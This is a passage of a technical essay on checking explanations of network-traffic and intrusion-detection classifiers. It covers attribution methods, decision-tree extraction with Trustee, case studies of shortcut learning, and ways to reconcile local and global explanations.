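Here x is the flow, x′ is the reference input, and p is the probability of the app. The integral averages the gradient along the line between x′ and x.

For one Zoom flow, the bytes around the server name, www3.zoom.us, were among the most important, with a peak of 6% of the total. The attribution may be right about that flow, but the classifier can evidently recognize most apps without the name. When the researchers replaced the name with random values throughout the dataset, the F1 score fell by only 0.62 percentage points from 82.28%. Padding the name to 255 bytes, as a draft encryption standard does, lowered the score by 3.49 points, but it also pushes other useful bytes beyond the 512-byte limit.

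Two choices limit what these attributions mean. First, the researchers set all packet sizes, directions and timings to the reference value before calculating the attributions, which therefore explain the output for an altered flow. Second, the reference input is all zeros, so the first factor in the formula is zero for any byte that is itself zero, and that byte gets an attribution of zero however much the classifier depends on it.

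A method based on plain gradients has the opposite problem, since it can attribute a decision to values that never change. In *Explaining Deep Learning Models for Per-packet Encrypted Network Traffic Classification* (2022), Garcia, Bartlett and colleagues examined an email packet that a network had classified as a file transfer with 99% confidence. The strongest attribution fell on the IP addresses, although these had been set to zero in every packet. They speculate that the network had learned to react to the zeros, but a value that is the same in every packet cannot help to tell email from file transfers. A gradient measures how the output would respond to a different value, even if no packet in the data has one.

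The attributions also suggested that the network mostly used packet headers, so the researchers retrained it on only the first 60 bytes to test this. The average F1 score rose by a factor of 1.02, and the model became 11 times smaller and 22 times faster. Headers are therefore enough for the task, but this doesn't prove that the original network ignored the payload, because the retrained one may have learned something different.

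### Checking one attribution

An operator can test an attribution before relying on it, and none of these checks requires a correct label.

The easiest check is to rerun a sampling method such as LIME or Kernel SHAP with new random seeds. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies several sources of uncertainty in LIME explanations. If the port ranks first in all of ten runs, sampling noise is not the problem. If it ranks first in six and packet size in four, the analyst needs more samples or should treat the two as tied. Stable results can still be wrong, since every run uses the same reference set and includes impossible mixtures of feature values.

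She should then change the reference set, for example from all recent traffic to recent benign traffic on the same service. In the two-feature example, a change like this moved the port's contribution from +0.43 to +0.02. If the contributions change that much, she has to include the reference set in the explanation, as in "compared with benign flows from high ports, the low port added 0.43".

The most direct check is to replace the top features and run the classifier again. Replacing port 5555 with a high port lowers the output from 0.857 to 0.40, which confirms that the port matters for the alert. Replacing the small packets with large ones raises the output to 0.90. When there are many features, she should also replace the same number of randomly chosen ones, because any change might alter the output. In the non-Tor data of Ponraj and colleagues, for example, keeping a random 5% of the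 units preserved 42.4% of the classifications, so a method that scored 45% would be barely better than random selection.

A feature can matter even if replacing it has little effect, because a related feature may supply the same information. Replacing packet count, byte count and average packet size together helps, with all three values taken from one real flow so that they are consistent.

Comparing methods is the least conclusive check, but *AnomalyAID* (2024) illustrates why one might try it. Six methods, including LIME and SHAP, produced different feature lists for the same decision of the same model. One list began with the source port, another with the duration and a third with packets per second. Some disagreement is legitimate, since a gradient and a comparison with a reference set measure different things. Agreement can also mislead, because LIME and Kernel SHAP may both query the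 classifier on the same unrealistic flows. When methods disagree about a feature, replacing its value in the flow shows how it affects this output.

### When the attribution matches the operator's rule

The operator's port rule helped to label the training data, so a classifier that learned those labels well should depend on the port whether or not low ports have anything to do with attacks. An attribution to the port can therefore pass all these checks without showing that the rule is right. The operator will probably still find it reassuring, since it is the reason she would have given herself.

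In weak supervision, the labels already contain the expert's beliefs, so an attribution that matches those beliefs shows that the classifier learned them from the labels. If the labels came from an independent source, the match would be some evidence that the classifier had learned something real about the traffic.

The third application of Traffic-Explainer comes close to this situation. Ponraj and colleagues wanted to infer which undersea cable a traceroute had crossed. According to one appendix, they derived a small set of labels from sharp rises in round-trip time, geographic locations and domain names. They trained a classifier, found that the explanations highlighted the same rises, and took this as confirmation that the mapping was reliable. But if the rises helped determine the labels, a classifier would learn to use them even if the labels named the wrong cables. According to another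 appendix, the labels were instead source-destination pairs. In that case, the classifier could succeed by learning what each route looks like, without identifying a cable.

An attribution that matches no rule can be more informative. If the top feature is the flow's duration, which no rule mentions, the classifier has learned a correlation between duration and the rules' votes. That correlation could be a useful sign of attacks the operator had not thought of, or a shortcut, such as one based on a timeout in the flow meter.

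To test the rule itself, she needs flows whose true class she knows from other evidence. Suppose she collects 50 flows from ports below 6600, and the machines' owners confirm that the flows are harmless. If the classifier labels 45 of them as attacks, and the port has the highest attribution each time, the explanations are probably accurate and the port rule is wrong.

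## Describing the whole classifier with a decision tree

Fifty attributions explain fifty decisions, but a classifier may process millions of flows a day. To describe its general behavior, an engineer can fit one surrogate model to all of it. The usual choice is a decision tree, which applies one yes-or-no test after another until it reaches an answer, because people can follow each path from top to bottom. This procedure, known as model extraction, has three steps:

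1. Run the classifier on many flows and record its outputs.
2. Train a decision tree on these flows, with the classifier's outputs as the labels.
3. Run both models on flows that played no part in step 2, and measure how often they agree.

The third step gives the fidelity, and none of the steps needs correct labels. FLAMENCO's tree, by contrast, came from the rules, not the model.

### Growing a tree from the classifier's outputs

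A tree-building algorithm looks for the test that best separates the flows the classifier labeled attacks from those it labeled benign, then repeats the search within each resulting group. A common score for a group is its Gini impurity:

impurity = 1 − Σ p(y)²

p(y) is the share of the group that received label y. If the classifier labels 400 of 1,000 flows as attacks, the group's impurity is 1 − 0.4² − 0.6² = 0.48. If 500 of the flows come from low ports and include all 400 attacks, splitting by port gives groups with impurities of 0.32 and 0, an average of 0.16. If splitting by packet size gives two groups of 500 with 220 and 180 attacks, the average is 0.477. The algorithm therefore tests the port first.

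Data run out quickly as the tree grows. If every test halves a group, 10,000 flows shrink to about ten after ten tests, and a split chosen from ten flows may reflect only chance. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) solve this by creating more data, since the classifier can label as many inputs as they like. They fit a mixture of bell curves to the training inputs. At each point in the tree, they draw new inputs from this mixture that satisfy all the conditions on the path so far, and label them with the classifier.

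In twelve comparisons, none with network traffic, their trees always had higher fidelity than trees from CART, a standard algorithm that used only the original data. The gains were often small. For a random forest that classified breast cancer cases, fidelity measured by F1 was 0.957, compared with 0.945 for CART. They also prove that, with enough samples, their tree approaches the best tree of a given size that this step-by-step search can find. That tree may still imitate the classifier badly if the classifier is too complex for a tree of that size.

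The method treats features as independent within each bell curve, so it can produce the same kind of impossible flows as SHAP. Operators who use weak supervision can usually avoid this by running the classifier on real flows instead, since they have plenty of unlabeled traffic.

People seem able to read such trees. Bastani and colleagues gave 46 graduate students with a machine-learning background a 31-node tree and a shorter list of if-then rules, both extracted from a model of diabetes risk. On a question about which conditions applied to one group of patients, 91% answered correctly with the tree and 65% with the list. Network operators might do worse than these students, or better if they work with the features every day.

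A small tree can expose a gross mistake. In the shorter companion paper *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) trained forests to predict whether breast cancer would return within two years, deliberately including a feature that gave the time until it returned. They extracted ten trees of seven nodes each. The invalid feature appeared in all ten and was the first test in six.

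A feature's absence from the tree is weaker evidence than its presence. Gender appeared in seven of ten trees that described forests predicting students' grades. In the other three forests, changing the student's gender still moved the predicted grade by 0.11 to 0.32 points out of 20. An operator who finds no port test in a small tree therefore can't conclude that the classifier ignores the port.

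### How Trustee selects a tree

Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, built Trustee to find faults in network classifiers. It takes a trained model and a dataset, normally the training data, and works as follows with the settings they suggest as a starting point:

1. Run the classifier on all the data and store its outputs.
2. Draw a random 30% of the flows and divide them into a training part and a test part.
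3. Fit a tree to the training part with CART.
4. Find the test flows on which the tree and the classifier disagree, and add them to the data again with the classifier's outputs, so that later samples contain more of them.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 fifty times and keep the tree with the highest fidelity.
6. Prune this tree to the ten branches that cover the most flows.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 ten times, and output the tree that agrees most often with the other nine.

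Trustee fits 500 trees to produce one. In an experiment on its design, re-adding the disputed flows made no difference for simple classifiers. For the most complex classifier, whose extracted tree had up to 1,491 nodes, it made the tree about 20% smaller and raised fidelity by 2% to 3%.

Step 7 guards against unlucky samples. When Jacobs and colleagues ran Trustee fifty times without it, most of the trees agreed closely, but a few agreed with the rest on only about 80% of flows. This agreement covers only the trees' outputs, which can match even if their tests differ.

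Bastani and colleagues used a stricter measure, the share of positions at which two extracted trees have the same feature and the same threshold. It was 0.52 with 2,000 samples per split and 0.67 with 20,000, so about a third of the tests still changed between runs even with the larger sample. An operator who plans to read the tests, and perhaps rewrite a rule because of them, should extract several trees and trust only the tests that recur.

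Trustee also produces a trust report to help an expert look for three kinds of fault:

- **Shortcut learning.** The report shows the pruned tree and the share of flows on each branch. If two or three features separate the classes almost perfectly, the classifier may have found a shortcut, though the task may also just be easy.
- **Spurious correlations.** The engineer removes the most important feature, retrains the classifier and extracts a new tree. If accuracy barely falls after several rounds, many features in the data give away the class.
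- **Failure on unfamiliar data.** The report plots the values of each important feature. If real networks produce other values, the classifier may fail there.

These faults overlap, and the same classifier can have all three. The report is only grounds for suspicion. Jacobs and colleagues confirmed their suspicions by changing the traffic or collecting more of it.

### A perfect imitation that used the wrong bytes

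Jacobs and colleagues' first case is a neural network that separates VPN traffic from other traffic using the first 784 bytes of each recorded session. The network's developers had reported precision and recall of at least 99.9%, and Jacobs and colleagues reached an average F1 of 0.955 when they reproduced it.

Trustee extracted a tree with three tests, on bytes 49, 43 and 47, whose predictions matched the network's on every test session. None of these bytes describes VPN traffic. The non-VPN recordings all contain an Ethernet header, which holds hardware addresses, but about 90% of the VPN recordings do not, so the bytes that follow are in different positions. The tree first tests whether byte 49 is at most 17. In most VPN sessions, this byte is the protocol number, either 6 or 17, while in the other sessions it is part of a hardware address.

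To check the tree, Jacobs and colleagues changed these three bytes in the VPN sessions to resemble non-VPN ones. If the tree described the network's reasoning, the network would now misclassify every VPN session. They then altered longer ranges of bytes:

| Bytes altered | Network's average F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

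Changing the three bytes had no effect on the network. The tree had a fidelity of 1.00 on the original sessions, but it would disagree with the network almost every time on the altered VPN sessions. It had led the researchers to the right kind of fault, the network's dependence on how the sessions were recorded, but it identified the wrong bytes. *AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2023), a talk on the work, points to byte 23, which gives the recording's link type and is 1 for non-VPN sessions and 101 for VPN sessions.

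The results for the longer ranges are harder to interpret. Putting random bytes in a header produces recordings unlike any in the training data, so some of the drop in F1 may be due to that mismatch rather than the loss of a shortcut.

### A classifier that missed 1,000 attacks

The second case uses CICIDS2017, a laboratory dataset with benign traffic and 13 kinds of attack. A random forest trained on its 78 flow features had an F1 of 0.99. One of the attacks is Heartbleed, in which someone tricks a server into sending back part of its memory. The test data contained only three Heartbleed flows, so Jacobs and colleagues repeated flows from the rare classes until all classes were equally common, then retrained the forest.

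The extracted tree had 899 nodes, far too many to read. After it was pruned to three branches, its first test was whether the largest packet from the server exceeded about 12,000 bytes. That test alone identified every Heartbleed flow. Without that feature, the total time between the server's packets worked almost as well, because the attacker in the laboratory had kept the connection open between requests, which produced unusually long flows.

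Jacobs and colleagues then generated 1,000 new Heartbleed flows with the same attack tool, but closed the connection after each successful request. The forest detected none of them, and its F1 for Heartbleed fell from 1 to 0.

The tree may also have failed to explain the forest's decisions on these flows. According to the paper, the server's largest packets were about as large as before, so the pruned tree would still have classified the flows as Heartbleed, while the forest did not. The tree's fidelity, which was 0.99 on the original data, would then have been zero on the new attacks. But the later talk describes the new flows as similar to benign traffic in the bytes the server sent, which leaves some doubt about the size of the largest packet.

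### Substitute features and a test on a real network

The third case is nPrintML, an intrusion detector trained on the same laboratory data. It treats each bit in the headers of the first five packets as a separate feature, giving 4,480 features, and its F1 was 0.999. A decision tree pruned to four branches reproduced its decisions with a fidelity of 0.999. The tree's first tests were on bits of the time-to-live (TTL) field, a counter that the sender's operating system sets and each router on the way reduces by one. Most attacks came from a Kali Linux machine, where the counter starts at 64, and the DDoS attack came from Windows 8.1, where it starts at 128. All the attackers were outside the network and the benign machines were inside. A model could therefore use the TTL bits to separate the classes without detecting any sign of an attack.

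Jacobs and colleagues removed these bits and retrained the detector, then repeated the process with the next most important features until only bits from the TCP options field were left. The F1 was still 0.990. When so many features can substitute for one another, a tree can contain one set of features while the classifier could perform equally well with another, as happened with the VPN network.

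They also tested the original detector on 4,047 flows from a university campus. Its average F1 was 0.282, and it detected none of the denial-of-service attacks. The labels came from Suricata, an intrusion detection system that matches traffic against written rules, and flows without an alert were counted as benign. These labels are similar to weak labels, so Suricata's mistakes could explain part of the low score.

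The results for port scans are more convincing because the tree correctly described a weakness that appeared on the campus network. In the laboratory data, most scans consisted of one packet, and one branch of the tree identified scans by the lack of a second packet. Most of the campus scans had a second packet, and the detector found only 14% of them.

In a fourth case, the tree indicated that Kitsune, an anomaly detector, recognized the Mirai botnet mainly by the number of packets. When Jacobs and colleagues spaced out the attack packets, Kitsune's scores fell into the range of benign traffic.

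Trustee's fidelity was at least 0.99 in all seven of its case studies. Jacobs and colleagues chose models with public code and data and note that these do not represent the whole field. The cases are good evidence that extracting a tree can reveal serious faults, but they can't show how common such faults are in network classifiers or how often Trustee would miss one.

### Fidelity on the flows that matter

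As with FLAMENCO's tree, high overall agreement can hide disagreement on rare attacks, and pruning makes this more likely. Consider an invented tree for 10,000 flows, of which the classifier labels 100 as attacks:

| Branch | Flows | Classifier's output |
|---|---|---|
| Web replies | 6,000 | Benign |
| Name lookups | 3,200 | Benign |
| Backups | 700 | Benign |
| Low port, many packets | 60 | Attack |
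| Low port, uniform packet size | 40 | Attack |

Pruning to the three largest branches removes both attack branches. If flows from the removed branches receive the most common label, the tree labels every flow "benign". It then agrees with the classifier on 99% of all flows but on none of the attacks.

F1 can hide the problem, depending on how the researcher averages it. The tree's F1 is 0 for attacks and 0.995 for benign flows. The plain average is 0.50, but the average weighted by class size is 0.985. Reporting separate figures for each output avoids having to choose an average.

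Pruning a decision tree can lower its F1 score without reducing its accuracy. *Robust and Explainable Divide-and-Conquer Learning for Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes decision trees that serve as the classifier itself. On one intrusion dataset, pruning made a tree up to 4,500 times smaller, leaving 177 nodes, with no loss of accuracy, but F1 fell because the pruning had removed branches for the rarer classes.

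Balancing the classes before extraction by copying flows from rare attacks keeps those attacks in the tree. In the Heartbleed case, it raised the attack's share of the data to about 7%, enough for its branch to survive when only three branches remained. But when Trustee splits the data, copies of the same flow can land in both the training and test sets, which inflates fidelity because the tree is tested on flows it was trained on. Fidelity should therefore be measured on distinct flows that Trustee never received.

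Balancing also makes an attack branch look more reliable than it will be in use. The relevant figure for an alert is the fidelity at its leaf, the end point of the branch, which *ReasonX* (2026) defines as the estimated probability that the classifier gives the same output as the tree at that leaf. For example, a tree with one attack leaf might agree with the classifier on 99% of the flows the classifier labels attacks and 99% of those it labels benign. In a balanced sample of 10,000 flows, the attack leaf receives 4,950 flows that the classifier labels attacks and 50 that it labels benign, so its fidelity is 99%. In ordinary traffic, where the classifier labels 100 of 10,000 flows attacks, the leaf receives 99 of each, so its fidelity is 50%.

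An operator can grow the tree on balanced data, then measure each leaf's fidelity on ordinary traffic. She can also rank the attack and benign branches separately when pruning. In the invented tree, keeping the two largest branches of each kind would preserve both ways the classifier detects an attack.

### Later tests and alternatives

*Using Explainable AI for Neural Network-Based Network Attack Detection* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies Trustee to a neural network that detects DNS cache poisoning, an attack that sends victims to the wrong address by forging answers to name lookups. The first test in the resulting tree is one bit of a packet's TTL field, and it separates 7,497 of the 9,215 malicious samples from everything else. Since the same field identified the attackers' machines in the nPrintML case, the natural next step would be to evaluate the detector on traffic from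 another network. Several leaves contain only one or two samples, so the tests leading to them may reflect chance patterns in the data.

*UNAD+* (2026) likewise fits a decision tree to a random forest that classifies attacks, to look for overreliance on a few features. The faults that Trustee found persist. According to *Beyond Measurement Metrics* (2026), metadata from the recording and lower-layer protocol fields can still reveal the class in data for encrypted-traffic classifiers. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026) proposes using statistical tests to search the dataset itself for such features. These tests could alert an engineer to a shortcut in the data, and an extracted tree can suggest whether the classifier uses it.

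However, a small model trained to imitate a classifier may exaggerate a shortcut. *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers* (2026) compares a large traffic classifier with much smaller models, some of which learned from its outputs. When the researchers planted a shortcut that was usually but not always right, the small models relied on it about twice as much as the large one. Learning from the large model's outputs did not increase this reliance, so the small models' size seems to be the cause. If small decision trees behave the same way, a shortcut at the top of a tree may matter less to the classifier than it appears to, and the engineer should measure its effect on the classifier directly.

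Some classifiers can be converted into a single decision tree that gives the same output for every input. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a 2020 method that finds the smallest such tree for a random forest or a boosted ensemble of trees. The tree would match the original classifier even on unfamiliar traffic, but it may still be too large to read. The method does not apply to an LSTM.

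Using the rules themselves as the detector also avoids imperfect imitation. *IDSForge* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network on benign traffic to produce ranges of normal values, such as a mean packet length between 120 and 860 bytes, and converts them into rules that Suricata runs directly. A flow that matches no rule raises an alert, and the explanation lists the conditions the flow violates in the nearest rule. The paper reports that even rule extractors designed for security disagree with the detector they explain on up to 7.17% of flows, whereas its own explanations cannot disagree with the detector.

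In its developers' own tests, IDSForge's F1 was at least 98.79% on six public datasets, but it produced 15,850 rules for CICIDS2017 alone. An operator can read the few conditions behind one alert, but she can't read 15,850 rules to learn how the detector behaves as a whole. She would still need a summary, which can leave out some of that behavior.

### Comparing the tree with the labeling functions

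Bastani, Jacobs, Zou and their colleagues all extracted trees from models trained on labels other than weak ones, or on no labels. Extracting a tree from a weakly supervised classifier, as described below, needs no new technique, but their experiments do not test it.

The tree has to learn from the end classifier's outputs, not the weak labels. A tree fitted to the weak labels would mostly reproduce the operator's rules, whatever the classifier had learned. If the classifier assigned every flow to the same class, as several LSTMs in the FLAMENCO experiments apparently did, a tree fitted to its outputs would have no tests, and the operator would notice the problem immediately.

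She also has to choose whether to fit the tree to the classifier's yes-or-no answers or to its probabilities. The two-feature classifier in the earlier example outputs 0.857 or 0.90 for low ports and 0.40 or 0.50 for high ports, depending on packet size. If it raises an alert above 0.5, the port alone determines the answer. The extracted tree then has perfect fidelity with one test, "source port at most 6600", and the size rule doesn't appear in it. A tree fitted to the probabilities could show that packet size changes the output by 0.04 to 0.10, which might change the answer in a closer case.

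With the tree beside her labeling functions, the operator can list where they differ. Each difference may be a useful generalization or an error:

| Difference | Useful if | Error if |
|---|---|---|
| The tree tests duration, which no rule mentions | Attacks on this network really are shorter | The attack and benign traffic came from flow meters with different timeouts |
| The tree's port limit is 6100, not 6600 | Ports 6101 to 6600 carry ordinary traffic | The training data had no flows from those ports, so any limit between the two fits equally well |
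| The tree has no test for the size rule | The rule was unreliable and the label model gave it little weight | Pruning removed a small but important branch |
| A branch contradicts a rule's vote | Other features show that the rule is wrong on these flows | Several rules with the same mistake outvoted a correct one |

Before she interprets a difference, she should run the classifier on flows from that branch. If the classifier disagrees with the tree there, the difference is only an error in the tree's imitation of the classifier. To check the port limit, she can vary the port of a few flows between 6100 and 6600 and see where the classifier's output changes.

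A second tree is also worth extracting from only the flows on which every rule abstained. The classifier has no votes to copy on these flows, so the tree shows how it extends the rules to traffic they don't cover. In a single tree for all traffic, the flows the rules cover could easily dominate the first few tests.

She can tell whether a difference is useful only by checking flows independently, as she does when she tests a rule. Suppose the classifier labels 200 flows as attacks although their weak labels favor "benign". She picks 50 at random and asks the owners of the machines involved. If 35 are real attacks, the classifier is right about roughly 70% of the disputed flows, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so it has learned something the rules missed. If only five are real, she has found a fault and can investigate the features used in the branch that contains most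 of the other 45.

She should also check some undisputed flows. The port rule may label replies from a web server on port 443 as attacks, and the classifier may have learned to do the same. The rule, the weak labels, the classifier and the tree would then all agree, so a sample of disputed flows would never include the mistake.

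## Comparing local and global explanations of the same classifier

An operator may extract a tree from her classifier, compute an attribution for one alert, and find that the two emphasize different features. The tree might send the flow to an attack leaf because of its low source port, while SHAP assigns most of the attribution to the TTL field. One of these explanations may be wrong about the classifier, or both may be right.

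Some detectors provide both local and global explanations. *UNAD+* uses LIME for single flows and a tree for the whole model, and treats the two as complementary. *L-XAIDS* (2025) uses LIME for local explanations and the ELI5 library for global ones. Few studies have measured whether such pairs agree.

### Four detectors and one agreement score

Kumar and Thing (2024), in *Evaluating The Explainability of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, compared Trustee with SHAP on four detectors, none of them weakly supervised:

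- Kitsune is a group of autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce normal traffic and raise an alarm when they reproduce something badly.
- HorusEye uses one lightweight autoencoder in the stage that they tested.
- ENIDrift turns each packet into 200 numbers and passes them to another group of autoencoders.
- HELAD combines an autoencoder with an LSTM that learns from the autoencoder's output.

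HELAD comes closest to weak supervision because a program produces the LSTM's training targets, although no operator wrote a rule for it. It is also the only detector without a SHAP result, because the computer ran out of memory with 200,000 packets and the LSTM took too long to train with 20,000.

The agreement scores come from a recording of the Mirai botnet with about 760,000 packets, some 640,000 of them anomalous. Kumar and Thing did not simply compare the two lists of top features, because Trustee describes all the traffic and SHAP describes whichever samples an analyst selects. They calculated a score for one part of the tree at a time:

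1. Choose a path from the top of the tree to a leaf, and list the features it tests.
2. Run SHAP on samples that follow this path, and rank the features by the average size of their SHAP values.
3. Divide the number of tested features that are among SHAP's top features by the number of tested features.

Each detector's score is the average over three paths, with at least 300 samples on each. Kumar and Thing also measured how well the tree imitates the detector, and how much of each method's top ten stayed the same over three runs:

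| Detector | Agreement | Fidelity, full tree | Fidelity, pruned tree | SHAP top ten shared between runs | Trustee top ten shared between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HorusEye | 0.381 | −1.365 | about 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Kitsune | 0.167 | 0.786 | 0.721 | 0.933 | 0.833 |
| ENIDrift | 0 | 0.715 | about 0 | 0.133 | 0.033 |
| HELAD | none | 0 | 0 | none | 0.200 |

Fidelity here is R², a measure for numerical outputs. It is 1 for a perfect imitation of the detector, 0 for an imitation no better than always giving the detector's average output, and negative for a worse one.

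Kumar and Thing conclude that the two methods agree for HorusEye and conflict for Kitsune and ENIDrift. I would not rely on that ranking. HorusEye has the highest agreement in the table, but its full tree matches the detector's output less closely than a constant would, and its pruned tree has no tests. SHAP therefore agrees with a tree that does not describe the detector, and even then more than 60% of the tested features are missing from SHAP's list.

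Kitsune's average of 0.167 may also be wrong, because its three paths scored 0.4, 0.6 and 0.1, which average 0.367. With that correction, Kitsune and HorusEye score almost the same. The spread between paths is probably the most useful result in the study, since it suggests that agreement depends heavily on which traffic the analyst examines.

For ENIDrift, neither method produces consistent feature lists. SHAP's lists shared 13% of their features, compared with an average of 5% for two random lists of ten features out of 200. With so little consistency within each method, the two methods' lists could hardly match each other. The measure also puts Trustee at a disadvantage here, because ENIDrift's full tree has only two tests, and a list of two features can fill at most 20% of a top ten.

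Matching features by name can also understate agreement, because the detectors' features include the same statistic over several time windows. For HorusEye, the tree's top three features include the spread of packet sizes over 1.5 seconds, and SHAP's top three include both that feature and the same spread over 100 milliseconds. If the tree had tested only the 100-millisecond version and SHAP had ranked only the 1.5-second version highly, the score would count this as a disagreement, although an operator would learn much the same from both.

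Kumar and Thing suggest that the conflicts arise because SHAP reflects most samples in a subset while Trustee looks for the boundary across all the data, because the methods optimize different things, and because the choice of subset matters. Running SHAP on one path at a time was meant to reduce the first difference, but it doesn't remove it, because Trustee still chose each test to separate a larger group than the one that reaches the leaf. Kumar and Thing leave the cause for future work. They also contradict themselves on stability, reporting in their results that SHAP is more stable, which matches the table, but concluding that Trustee is.

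### A rule that matters for 147 windows

A newer comparison is easier to interpret, although it comes from a bachelor thesis and concerns cars. In *Building Trust in Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems Through XAI Methods*, Jingya Fu (2026) adapted the same approach to a neural network that classifies traffic on a vehicle's internal network in windows of 64 messages, each with 82 features. The dataset labels every message as benign or malicious, so this classifier is not weakly supervised either.

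After pruning, Trustee's tree has one test, which classifies a window as an attack if the shortest gap between two messages with the same identifier on the same interface is at most 3.41 milliseconds. SHAP ranks this feature first in both leaves, so the two explanations agree completely. The tree matches the network on 96.1% of 10,000 test windows, but it misses 376 of the 1,096 windows that the network flags, including all 141 flagged windows from attacks that abuse UDS, a protocol for diagnosing and updating a car's components.

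The full tree contains the missing rule. If the gap is longer than 3.41 milliseconds but at least one message came from an interface called can9, the window is an attack. That leaf receives 147 test windows, of which 140 are UDS attacks. SHAP's results for the can9 feature depend on which windows it explains:

| Windows | Number | Rank of can9 among 82 features | Average size of its SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
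| Short gap | 732 | 73 | 0.0002 |
| Longer gap | 9,268 | 58 | 0.0023 |
| Longer gap and can9 present | 147 | 1 | 0.1336 |

The 147 windows are part of the 9,268, and averaged over that larger group they would contribute 0.1336 × 147 / 9,268 = 0.0021, nearly all of the 0.0023. The match is approximate because Fu explained at most 300 windows from each group. The feature that matters most for one type of attack therefore ranks 58th in the larger group, which includes that attack.

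Fu takes the agreement between SHAP and the full tree as confirmation that the network uses can9. That is likely, because the SHAP method here uses the network's gradients and would give zero to an input the network ignored. But Fu did not remove or change the interface feature, so we don't know how many UDS detections would remain without it.

*XAI and Statistical Analysis for Reliable Intrusion Detection in the UAVIDS-2025 Dataset* (2026) describes a milder difference. Delay, hop count and jitter had more weight in the model's local explanations than in its global ranking. The researchers judged this from charts, so it is weaker evidence.

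### Features that push both ways

Averages can also hide a feature that affects every decision. Suppose a classifier flags large packets from low ports, which could be amplification replies, and small packets from high ports, which could be probes from a scan:

| | Small packets | Large packets |
|---|---|---|
| Low port | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| High port | 0.90 | 0.10 |

If each kind of flow makes up a quarter of the traffic, the average output is 0.50. Revealing only the port or only the size leaves it at 0.50. SHAP assigns the whole change of 0.40, up or down, to whichever feature is revealed second, so averaging over the two orders gives each feature +0.20 or −0.20.

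Changing only the port reverses every decision. Yet the port's average contribution is exactly zero over all the traffic, and also over low ports alone and high ports alone.

Averaging the absolute values of the contributions gives 0.20, which shows that the port matters. But this method fails if the reference set has the same port as the flows being explained, as in an earlier example.

A tree-building algorithm has trouble with this classifier too. Half of all flows are attacks, and splitting on either feature gives two groups that are also half attacks, so neither split reduces the impurity. An algorithm that stops when no split reduces impurity would produce a tree with no splits, which agrees with the classifier half the time. If the algorithm split anyway, one more level would make the tree match the classifier exactly.

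Fu's network behaves similarly on real messages, where the effect of the gap between messages evidently depends on the rest of the window. In one window from a replay attack, the short gap added 8.28 to the network's log-odds score for "attack". In a masquerading attack that the network missed, the gap was also shorter than average, but it pushed the score towards "benign".

### Splits and contributions

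A tree shows tests that separate the classifier's answers, while SHAP shows how far each feature moved an output away from a reference. These can differ even when nothing is rare or cancels out. For the earlier two-feature classifier with an alert threshold of 0.5, a tree that tested only the port matched every answer, yet SHAP gave small packet size a value of −0.07 with one reference set. Both results are correct because packet size changes the probability but never moves it across the threshold.

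Correlated features cause another difference. If a classifier uses both packet count and byte count, and the two nearly always rise together, a tree may use only one of them, while SHAP can attribute the prediction to both.

A feature can also matter to the classifier as a whole but get little credit in the explanation of a single alert. Suppose the first test in a tree removes all web traffic, and an alert reaches a leaf five tests later. Every flow at that leaf passed the first test, so if the analyst takes SHAP's reference set from the same leaf, the feature in that test hardly varies. SHAP then gives it little credit, although the classifier would have classified a web reply differently.

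### Adding up local explanations

The usual way to turn SHAP values into a global ranking, as Pekár and colleagues explain, is to average their absolute values over the whole dataset:

importance(j) = (1/N) × Σ |φ(i, j)|

Here φ(i, j) is the contribution of feature j to the output for flow i, and N is the number of flows. The result shows which features move the output most on typical traffic. It doesn't show the direction of their effects, which other features those effects depend on, or the traffic for which they matter. A shortcut that contributes 0.5 on 1% of flows and nothing elsewhere has an importance of 0.005. A feature that moves every output by 0.01 ranks higher, even though it may never change an answer.

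An operator can recover some of this by averaging within each leaf of the tree, as Fu did, and by listing each feature's largest contribution as well as its average. The shortcut would then appear with a maximum contribution of 0.5. Even a complete summary describes only the fitted model. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) points out that SHAP and LIME outputs do not by themselves establish that a feature is causally relevant or that the model's use of it makes sense.

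Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a different kind of summary for LIME, which shows a person a few well-chosen decisions instead of an average. It first explains many decisions and gives each feature an importance:

importance(j) = √( Σ |w(i, j)| )

where w(i, j) is the weight of feature j in the explanation of decision i. It then picks explanations one at a time, always taking the one whose features add the most importance not yet covered.

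Suppose 99 of 100 explanations give the port a weight of 0.4, and one gives that weight to the TTL field instead. The importance is then 6.3 for the port and 0.63 for the TTL field. The method picks a port explanation first, then the TTL explanation, because a second port explanation would add nothing. Two explanations chosen at random would include the TTL explanation only 2% of the time. The method is good at finding rare reasons, but only among decisions that someone has already explained.

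### How many explanations to examine

If a shortcut drives 1% of decisions, the chance that 50 randomly chosen explanations include at least one of them is:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.395

If a shortcut is behind one decision in 100, an operator who reads 50 explanations will more likely than not see no sign of it. She would need to read 299 for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For a shortcut behind one decision in 10,000, she would need almost 30,000 explanations, which she would have to search with a program.

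These figures assume that every explanation of an affected decision names the shortcut. If only four in five do, 299 becomes 373.

Sampling from alerts can help a lot. In Fu's test data, the can9 leaf holds about 1.5% of all windows, so 50 random windows would include at least one about 52% of the time. But flagged UDS windows make up 141 of the 1,096 that the network classifies as attacks, so 50 random alerts would almost certainly include at least one. A shortcut that makes the classifier miss attacks would not appear among the alerts, so she should also sample windows classified as benign.

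Finding no sign of the shortcut in 299 explanations supports the claim that it drives less than 1% of decisions, but not the claim that the model never uses the port. A single decision refutes the second claim if changing only the port changes the output. An attribution to the port is a reason to run that test but can't replace it, because some methods give credit to features that don't affect the classifier's output. Finding no effect on any number of flows can't prove that the model never uses the port, but removing the port and everything computed from it from the inputs would make the claim true.

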